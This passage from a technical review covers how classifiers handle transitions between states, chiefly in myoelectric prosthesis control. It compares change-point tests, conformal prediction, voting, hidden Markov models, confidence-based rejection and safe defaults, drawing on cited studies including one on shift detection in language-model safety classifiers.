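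Arnold and Schäfer prefer to locate the boundary where the classifier's average output changes fastest, rather than where it equals 0.5. In most of their systems the two points nearly coincide, but in a model of atoms that change from a fixed arrangement to a freely flowing state, only the point of fastest change was close to the true boundary. Their method still fails for the perfect classifier in the Ising model, whose output both crosses 0.5 and changes fastest at too low a temperature.

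The technique is also limited on a sensor stream because a moving hand passes through each position only once, which leaves no repeated samples to average. Arnold and Schäfer could hold the Ising model at each temperature for as long as they liked, and they averaged 100,000 samples at each one. In the example with means at ±3 and a crossing time of 300 milliseconds, the scatter of a single window corresponds to 50 milliseconds of movement. The milling system of Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using the scores of eight windows together, and its states followed a fixed order, so no third class could interfere.

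### Testing the stream instead of the single input

A single score is noisy, so another family of methods tests whether a sequence of scores or features has changed. Change-point detection looks for the moment of the change. A common version, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total:

*g*_t = max(0, *g*_(t−1) + *z*_t − *k*)

Here *z*_t is the latest value's deviation from its usual level, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance, often 0.5, which keeps small deviations from adding up. The program raises an alarm when *g* exceeds a limit *h*.

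CUSUM can detect a large change quickly. A jump of three standard deviations adds 2.5 to the sum per decision, so the sum passes a limit of 10 after about five decisions. A limit of 5 would halve the delay, but even with independent readings it would produce a false alarm about once in 940 decisions, or every 15 seconds at 62 decisions a second. With a limit of 10, false alarms would be about 38 minutes apart. Overlapping windows make false alarms more frequent because neighbouring errors accumulate together, and they lengthen the delay because an abrupt change reaches the features only gradually. The alarm also doesn't identify the new regime, and the program needs a new usual level after every change.

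Other tests compare whole distributions. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, collect a batch of confidence values and compare it with a reference batch by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The test uses the largest gap between two curves:

*D* = max over *s* of |*F*_recent(*s*) − *F*_reference(*s*)|

where *F*(*s*) is the share of confidence values at or below *s*. Sun and Lampert argue that a threshold for single inputs can only trade false alarms against missed cases, whereas a larger batch can catch more cases at the same false-alarm rate.

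That advantage depends on the change lasting as long as the batch. An abrupt change of grip produces about ten mixed windows. In a batch of 100, they can move the curve by at most 0.1, even if all ten have confidence values never seen before. Two batches of 100 independent values from the same distribution differ by more than 0.19 in about one comparison out of twenty, so the transition can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. Batches of ten could reveal the transition in time, but each window shares 90% of its data with the next, so ten windows contain less than two windows' worth of separate signal.

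A long batch can also cause a false alarm. At 62 decisions a second, a batch of 100 covers 1.6 seconds, and the user may hold one grip for that whole time. If the reference pools all seven classes and the classifier is usually less confident about that grip, the test will detect a real difference, even though the classifier was trained on that grip.

These tests are better suited to lasting changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored four classifiers that label prompts to a language model as harmful or harmless. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 that all came from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or texts in another language variety. A KS monitor that compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference raised an alarm an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift began.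 When averaged over windows of 100 and 200 scores, the delay ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the combination of classifier and shift.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams. Leong counts only 87% as valid detections, because in the rest it raised an alarm before the shift began or on a matching stream without a shift. The alarms show that the scores had changed, but not that the classifier had become less accurate. Most of the new prompts were harmful and should have received different scores.

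Detection was much slower in a simulation where only some prompts came from the new source. The KS monitor needed that share to be 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. At the rate a prosthesis classifies inputs, that would take 15 seconds. Such a monitor might detect that a user changes grip more often than expected, but not that a particular change is under way.

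A monitor with a narrow reference can also mistake harmless inputs for outliers. When Leong used harmless prompts from five kinds of source instead of one, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Similarly, if a prosthesis's reference were recorded only during steady grips, ordinary transitions could trigger false alarms.

### A set of classes instead of one

Conformal prediction keeps the classifier but replaces its single answer with a set of classes. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside *n* labelled calibration examples and computes for each

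*a* = 1 − *p*(correct class | *x*)

so a high value means that the classifier gave the correct class a low probability. To reach a coverage of 1 − *ε*, the developer sorts these values from low to high and takes the one at position (1 − *ε*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the limit *q*. For a new input, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. This holds however poor the classifier is, though a poor one will produce large sets.

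Whether a transitional input produces a prediction set with both the old and the new class depends on the coverage. In the example with means at ±3, the classifier is right 99.87% of the time. At 99.9% coverage, the set contains both classes only within 0.09 of the midpoint, or 3% of the path. At 99%, no input gets both classes, and the set is empty wherever the confidence is below 98.3%, which is 22% of the path. At 90%, a class needs a probability of about 99.997% to be included, and the set is empty on 57% of the path. An empty set can serve as a warning, but at 90% coverage it also appears for about 10% of the windows inside regimes.

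The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to transitions, because calibration examples from settled regimes are not exchangeable with transitional inputs. Adding transitions to the calibration set restores the guarantee only on average across all inputs. If transitions make up 5% of the stream, coverage of 94.7% inside regimes and 0% during transitions still gives 90% overall.

Delay lowers coverage further just after a change, because the prediction set is likely to contain only the old class until most of the data in the window is new. If the new regime is familiar, coverage should recover after the last mixed window.

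Coverage stays low after a lasting shift to unfamiliar inputs. In Leong's tests, one classifier's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% when paraphrased harmful prompts replaced the harmless ones, and coverage for the other three fell to between 17.5% and 36.5%. The calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so these figures reflect a change in the correct label as well as a change in wording.

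One remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. On the same prompts, it raised the first classifier's coverage to 78.5%, but raised coverage for the other three by at most 1.5 percentage points. For those three, the program that estimated the weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it found no calibration example similar to the new inputs and gave every example the same minimal weight. The remedy also needs a sample of the new inputs. Each of these evaluations used 200, which would take more than three seconds to collect at 62 decisions a second, and most changes of grip are over by then.

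## How can a system act safely on doubtful outputs without reacting too late?

A system that flags an output as doubtful also needs a rule for what to do next. It can wait for more windows, output a safe class in the meantime, or slow the device down. Each rule delays some correct decisions, because a new grip can look just like a passing error in the first windows after a change.

Waiting for more decisions helps less when errors cluster in time. Suppose a classifier outputs the same wrong class in 10% of windows, and the system uses the majority of the latest nine decisions. If errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. But with 160-millisecond windows and 16-millisecond steps, nine consecutive windows cover only 288 milliseconds, less than twice as much signal as one window. Errors therefore come in runs, and five in a row are enough to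 make the majority wrong.

*Decision-change Informed Rejection Improves Robustness in Pattern Recognition-based Myoelectric Control* (Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme, 2023) compares ten rules on recordings that include transitions. The examples below use its settings unless stated otherwise.

### Voting and weighted fusion

The majority vote here outputs the most frequent class among the last nine decisions. If the classifier switches cleanly from "grip" to "open hand", the output stays "grip" for the first four new decisions and changes on the fifth. The vote therefore adds four steps, or 64 milliseconds, to the classifier's own delay.

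A vote removes short errors inside a regime but is much less effective between regimes. In the earlier example, the classifier outputs a third class five times in a row on the way from A to B. The vote switches to the third class at the fifth of those decisions and leaves it at the fifth decision for B, so the error still lasts five decisions but starts 64 milliseconds later. Even a run of four can get through, because the other five votes are split between A and B. Inside a regime, those five votes would all go to the same class and outvote the error.

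Bayesian fusion uses confidences instead of decisions, so a hesitant output counts for less than a confident one. It computes a score for each class *c*:

score(*c*) = ∏ (*p*ₙ(*c*) + *a*ₙ)

The product runs over the latest nine windows, *p*ₙ(*c*) is the probability of the class in each window, and *a*ₙ is a constant between about 0.9 and 1.4. Without the constants, a single probability near zero would rule out a class for as long as that window stayed in the product. If the classifier switches cleanly and with full confidence, fusion needs five new windows to change its output, as a vote does. It is faster only when the classifier is more confident about the new class than it was about the old one.

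### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model adds an assumption about how often the regime changes. For each new window it updates the probability of every class:

*P*ₜ(*c*) ∝ *p*(*x*ₜ | *c*) × ∑ *P*(*c* | *c*′) *P*ₜ₋₁(*c*′)

The sum runs over all possible previous classes *c*′ and gives the probability of *c* before the new window arrives. The factor in front measures how well the window fits *c*. The program then rescales the results so they add up to one.

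Suppose a user with seven classes changes movement every three seconds on average, or once in 188 windows. The chance of moving to any particular new class is then about 0.0009 per window. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to the new class and divides the rest equally among the others, the output switches to the new class at the second window, 16 milliseconds later than without the model. If it assigns only 60%, the output switches at the fourth window, a delay of 48 milliseconds. Unlike a vote, the model can adjust the delay to the strength of the evidence.

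However, the standard model treats each window as independent evidence, although neighbouring windows share 90% of their data, so its confidence rises too quickly. In the three-class example, it still outputs the third class for about five decisions, roughly 50 milliseconds late.

Raghu and colleagues tested a simpler, related method that raises the prior probability of the class LDA has just output to as much as 0.97. At that maximum, if the other six classes share the remaining 3% equally, the data must be more than 194 times as likely under a new class as under the current one for the output to change.

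### Withholding a decision or slowing the device

With fixed-threshold rejection, the system keeps the classifier's output if its confidence is high enough and otherwise outputs a safe class, usually "no movement". This adds no delay to confident decisions.

A sensible threshold depends on what errors cost. Say that a correct movement gains one unit, a wrong one loses *L* units, and a pause does neither. If *p* is the probability that the output is correct, moving pays off on average only when

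*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *L* = 4 it is 80%. The 97% threshold that Raghu and colleagues adopted for LDA from earlier work would imply that an error is 32 times as bad as a correct movement is good. That ratio seems too high for most hand movements. The threshold is more likely high because LDA's confidence overstates its accuracy.

Confidence scaling multiplies the probability of rest by 0.97 and the probability of each movement by 0.05, so a movement is selected only if it is at least 19.4 times as probable as rest. This protects against confusing rest with a movement, but it does little against confusion between two movements. For example, if grip and open hand have probabilities of 49.5% each and rest has 1%, the device still moves.

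Another scheme lengthens the window from 160 milliseconds to as much as 256 whenever confidence is low, and outputs "no movement" until confidence is high enough. The extra data improves the estimate during a steady state. Just after a change, however, confidence may be low because the window mixes data from the old and new states, and lengthening the window makes that mixing last longer.

A velocity ramp acts on every decision but limits its effect by starting each new movement slowly. In *A Decision-Based Velocity Ramp for Minimizing the Effect of Misclassifications*, Simon, Hargrove and colleagues (2011) reduced a prosthesis's speed after each change of decision, and both amputees and non-amputees used the ramp in real time. If, for example, the speed rose evenly from zero to full over 320 milliseconds, a wrong class lasting 80 milliseconds would move the hand only an eighth as far as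 it would at full speed. A correct movement would end up 160 milliseconds behind where it would have been without the ramp.

A system can also count the classifier's decisions and act once a class has enough of them. *Brain-machine interface to control a prosthetic arm with monkey ECoGs during periodic movements* describes using this method on signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain, because the classifier often made errors near changes of state. A higher threshold filters out more errors but delays the response, as a longer vote does.

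### Ten rules on the same transitions

Raghu and colleagues recorded 43 able-bodied people performing ramps for training and all 42 transitions for testing. They located each transition with a motion sensor. The classifiers were LDA, an SVM and an LSTM (the network with an internal memory).

Without any added rule, the three classifiers had similar error rates in steady states. The LSTM switched class least often there, but it took longer to leave the old class and settle on the new one. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contained no direct changes between movements.

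Voting and fusion reduced flicker but had no real effect on third-class errors. With voting or fusion, LDA and the SVM were no more stable in steady states than the LSTM was without either. The rejection schemes replaced some third-class errors with "no movement" and also reduced flicker slightly.

Whether rejection reduces errors depends on which errors one counts. The active error rate includes only wrong movements, while the total error rate also includes pauses during an intended movement. Replacing a correct "grip" with "no movement" leaves the number of wrong movements unchanged but adds to the total error. Most rejection schemes lowered active error and raised total error.

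Two schemes raised total steady-state error by more than 40%. One was an outlier detector that draws a boundary around the training examples of each class and rejects whatever falls outside all the boundaries. It had the lowest active error of all the schemes, but it also rejected many ordinary contractions because the continuous test recordings varied more than the ramps used for training. The other, onset locking, waits until muscle activity rises above the resting level, takes a majority vote of the first six decisions, and keeps the winning class until the muscles relax. When participants went straight from one movement to another, it kept outputting the class of the first movement.

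### A threshold that follows the decision stream

A fixed threshold has to suit both steady states and transitions. Decision-change informed rejection, which Raghu and colleagues propose, raises the threshold whenever the classifier changes its decision and then lowers it gradually:

Th = Th_min + (Th_max − Th_min) × e^(−*l*/*τ*)

*l* is the number of windows since the last change of decision. With Th_min = 0.4, Th_max = 0.989 and *τ* = 30, the threshold starts at 0.989 and falls to about 0.62 after 30 windows (480 milliseconds) and 0.48 after 60 (960 milliseconds). The table shows how long the rule withholds a new class if the classifier switches once and its confidence stays constant.

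| Confidence in the new class | Extra delay |
|---|---|
| 99% | none |
| 95% | 48 ms |
| 90% | 80 ms |
| 80% | 192 ms |
| 70% | 336 ms |
| 60% | 528 ms |

If the output flickers, every switch resets the threshold, so the hand stays still until the output settles. In the three-class example, the third class lasts five decisions, and its confidence never exceeds 0.86. The threshold falls only to 0.92 in that time, so the rule rejects all five. The hand pauses for about 130 milliseconds in total before it starts on B. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would let most or all of the wrong decisions through.

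The rule also reacts to harmless errors. If a single misclassified window interrupts a steady grip, the decision changes twice, once away from "grip" and once back. At 90% confidence, the grip then pauses for six windows, or 96 milliseconds.

With the LSTM, this rule gave fewer third-class errors than every other combination except the LSTM with confidence scaling, which added the most delay. The share of "no movement" during transitions rose by more than 40% for both the LSTM and the SVM. LDA gained less because it was often as confident when wrong as when right. An output with confidence above 0.989 passes even at the moment of a change, so the rule can't stop LDA's most confident errors.

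Raghu and colleagues also tried raising the threshold in proportion to how much the class probabilities had varied over the last nine windows. This rule, too, performed better than voting or fusion, but they consider the rule based on decision changes the most promising.

They set the new rule to reject about as often in steady states as a fixed threshold did, which makes the comparison during transitions fairer. But, as in their comparison of six classifiers, the start and end of each transition depended partly on the classifier's own decisions. They also tested only on recordings, so no user could react to a pause or a wrong movement. They call for a live study of how much each measure matters to users.

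### What rejection costs a user

Robertson, Englehart and Scheme (2019) had already tested fixed thresholds live in *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error*. Twenty-four able-bodied people steered a cursor to targets using four hand and wrist movements, which an SVM classified. Each person did 48 trials without rejection and then 48 at each of seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, in random order.

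Throughput, which combines the difficulty of the targets with the time taken to reach them, was better at every threshold than without rejection, and was best between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.80, many participants found the cursor sluggish or couldn't get it to start. The path to the target was most direct above 0.70, so a developer who looked only at the path would choose too high a threshold.

In the thesis *Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control* (2019), Robertson reports that 18.2% of decisions worked against the user when none were rejected. Rejection thresholds above 0.70 cut the error rate by nearly two-thirds. However, about half of the decisions rejected at a threshold of 0.65 were correct, as were nearly 60% of those rejected at 0.80.

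Rejection can still be worthwhile when it withholds one correct decision for every wrong one. Withholding a correct decision loses the user 16 milliseconds of movement, while a wrong decision moves the cursor the wrong way and the user has to move it back, which takes roughly twice as much time in total. Rejection also reduced the bounceback errors that occur when a user tries to stop, so some of the benefit probably came at transitions.

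The trials without rejection always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Robertson acknowledges this but thinks the effect was small, partly because rejection also helped in a later experiment where order could not affect the result. Practice can't explain the differences among the seven thresholds, because their order was random.

Safety rules can also add to each other's delays. In a smaller experiment in the thesis, the controller ignored very weak contractions as well as uncertain ones. In one recorded movement, the confidence passed the threshold of 0.70 after 0.55 seconds, but the cursor didn't move until 0.59 seconds, when the contraction was strong enough. Someone tuning each rule separately would not expect this extra delay of 40 milliseconds.

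### Rules that lock in an error

A state machine, like the one in the milling system, forbids impossible state changes. If the system is already in the wrong state, the same rule may stop it from returning to the correct one.

The leg-prosthesis classifier that Ahkami and colleagues tested used such a rule. From level ground it could switch to any of four modes (up or down stairs, up or down a ramp), but from each of those it could only stay in that mode or return to level ground. Suppose the wearer starts up a ramp and the classifier outputs "stairs up". To reach "ramp up", it first has to output "level ground", which is also wrong, and can then switch at the next heel contact or toe-off. The classifier for the stair mode distinguishes only stairs from level ground, so steps on a ramp may well differ from those it was trained on, and it could stay on "stairs up" for longer.

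Ahkami and colleagues chose this design because allowing every change would have required much more training data. They recommend adding a way to reset the system after a misclassification. This could be a timeout or a return to level ground after several uncertain steps.

In a hidden Markov model, a forbidden change has a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can overcome. A very small probability is safer because the model can then recover from a wrong state while still blocking most brief errors. For example, if the classifier gives 90% to the new class and divides the rest equally among six others, the model accepts even a change with a probability of one in a million at the fourth window.

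*A state-based, proportional myoelectric control method* describes another design that keeps each decision for a time. When the system detects a rise in muscle activity compared with the last 1.5 seconds, it classifies the latest 240 milliseconds and keeps that class until it detects the next change. This prevents the output from flickering between detections, but a wrong class also stays until the next one.

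Nine able-bodied people tested this method live and, on another day, an ordinary LDA classifier with a three-decision vote. The paper concludes that the new method made it easier to combine two movements, because targets that required both took only 59% longer than targets that required one. The averages imply about 108% for the ordinary classifier. But the added time was almost the same, at 1.8 seconds for the new method and 1.9 for the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier was also faster on both kinds of target (1.7 and 3.6 seconds, compared with 3.0 and 4.8), although the times are hard to compare because the tests were on different days. These results are weak evidence for classifying only once per movement.

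### Choosing the safe default

"No movement" is a good default for most prosthetic hands because the muscle signal usually sets the speed of movement. When the output is "no movement", the motors stop and the hand keeps its position, so it doesn't drop a cup it is holding. If the signal set the position instead, the same output could open the hand. The grasping test in *A state-based, proportional myoelectric control method* used position control, and the simulated hand returned to its starting position whenever muscle activity stopped.

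Robertson and colleagues suggest that continuing the previous movement may sometimes be better than stopping. This would keep the hand closing through a brief drop in the classifier's confidence. But it would do harm if confidence dropped because the user was trying to stop, and the system can't distinguish the two cases from confidence alone.

A powered leg can't default to rest as a hand can, because it has to support the wearer throughout the stride. Keeping the last mode is often reasonable on level ground, but at the top of a staircase that mode may be wrong. The ankle exoskeleton described earlier can withdraw its assistance when the classification is uncertain because the wearer can walk without it. The safety of a default therefore depends on how safe the body or machine is without the classifier's help.

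Monitoring systems can usually wait before acting on a doubtful output. If the monitor on the gearbox that changes speed 100 times a day ignores fault outputs for ten seconds after each change, the gearbox goes unmonitored for about 17 minutes a day, or 1.2% of the time. The monitor reports a lasting fault that appears in one of those periods at most ten seconds late. If the output is still doubtful after that, the monitor can alert a person, who has time to check. A prosthesis makes 62 decisions a second, which is too fast for a person to check them.

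### Building caution into the classifier

Training can also make a classifier cautious, without a separate rule that delays action. One of the nine controllers in the live test by Hariri and colleagues was a neural network whose training penalised wrong movements more than missed ones. The penalty doubled when the network output a wrong movement, and doubled again when the correct class was rest.

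Offline, this network was no more accurate than the same network with ordinary training (71.2% and 71.3%). In live use, the sixteen participants reached 70.8% of targets with it and 65.1% with the ordinarily trained network. The cursor slipped back out of the target 0.42 times per successful trial instead of 0.57, and travelled 6.7 pixels past the edge instead of 10.3. The improvement in completed targets is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It fits the other evidence that users benefit when a controller pauses instead of making a wrong movement.

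Some researchers would not force the system to choose a single class. *Training Movement Velocity Significantly Affects the Performance of Myoelectric Control* argues that signals between classes make control slower and less stable, and favours methods that control several movements at once, each to its own degree. Raghu and colleagues caution that these methods can also produce an unintended third movement during transitions.

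In the live test by Hariri and colleagues, the network trained without the start and end of each contraction had the highest completion rate, 72.7%. Its advantage over ordinary training was not statistically significant, and its successful trials took slightly longer (4.32 seconds compared with 4.16). Still, users did at least as well with a classifier trained on fewer transitions, perhaps because they could see its errors and correct for them.
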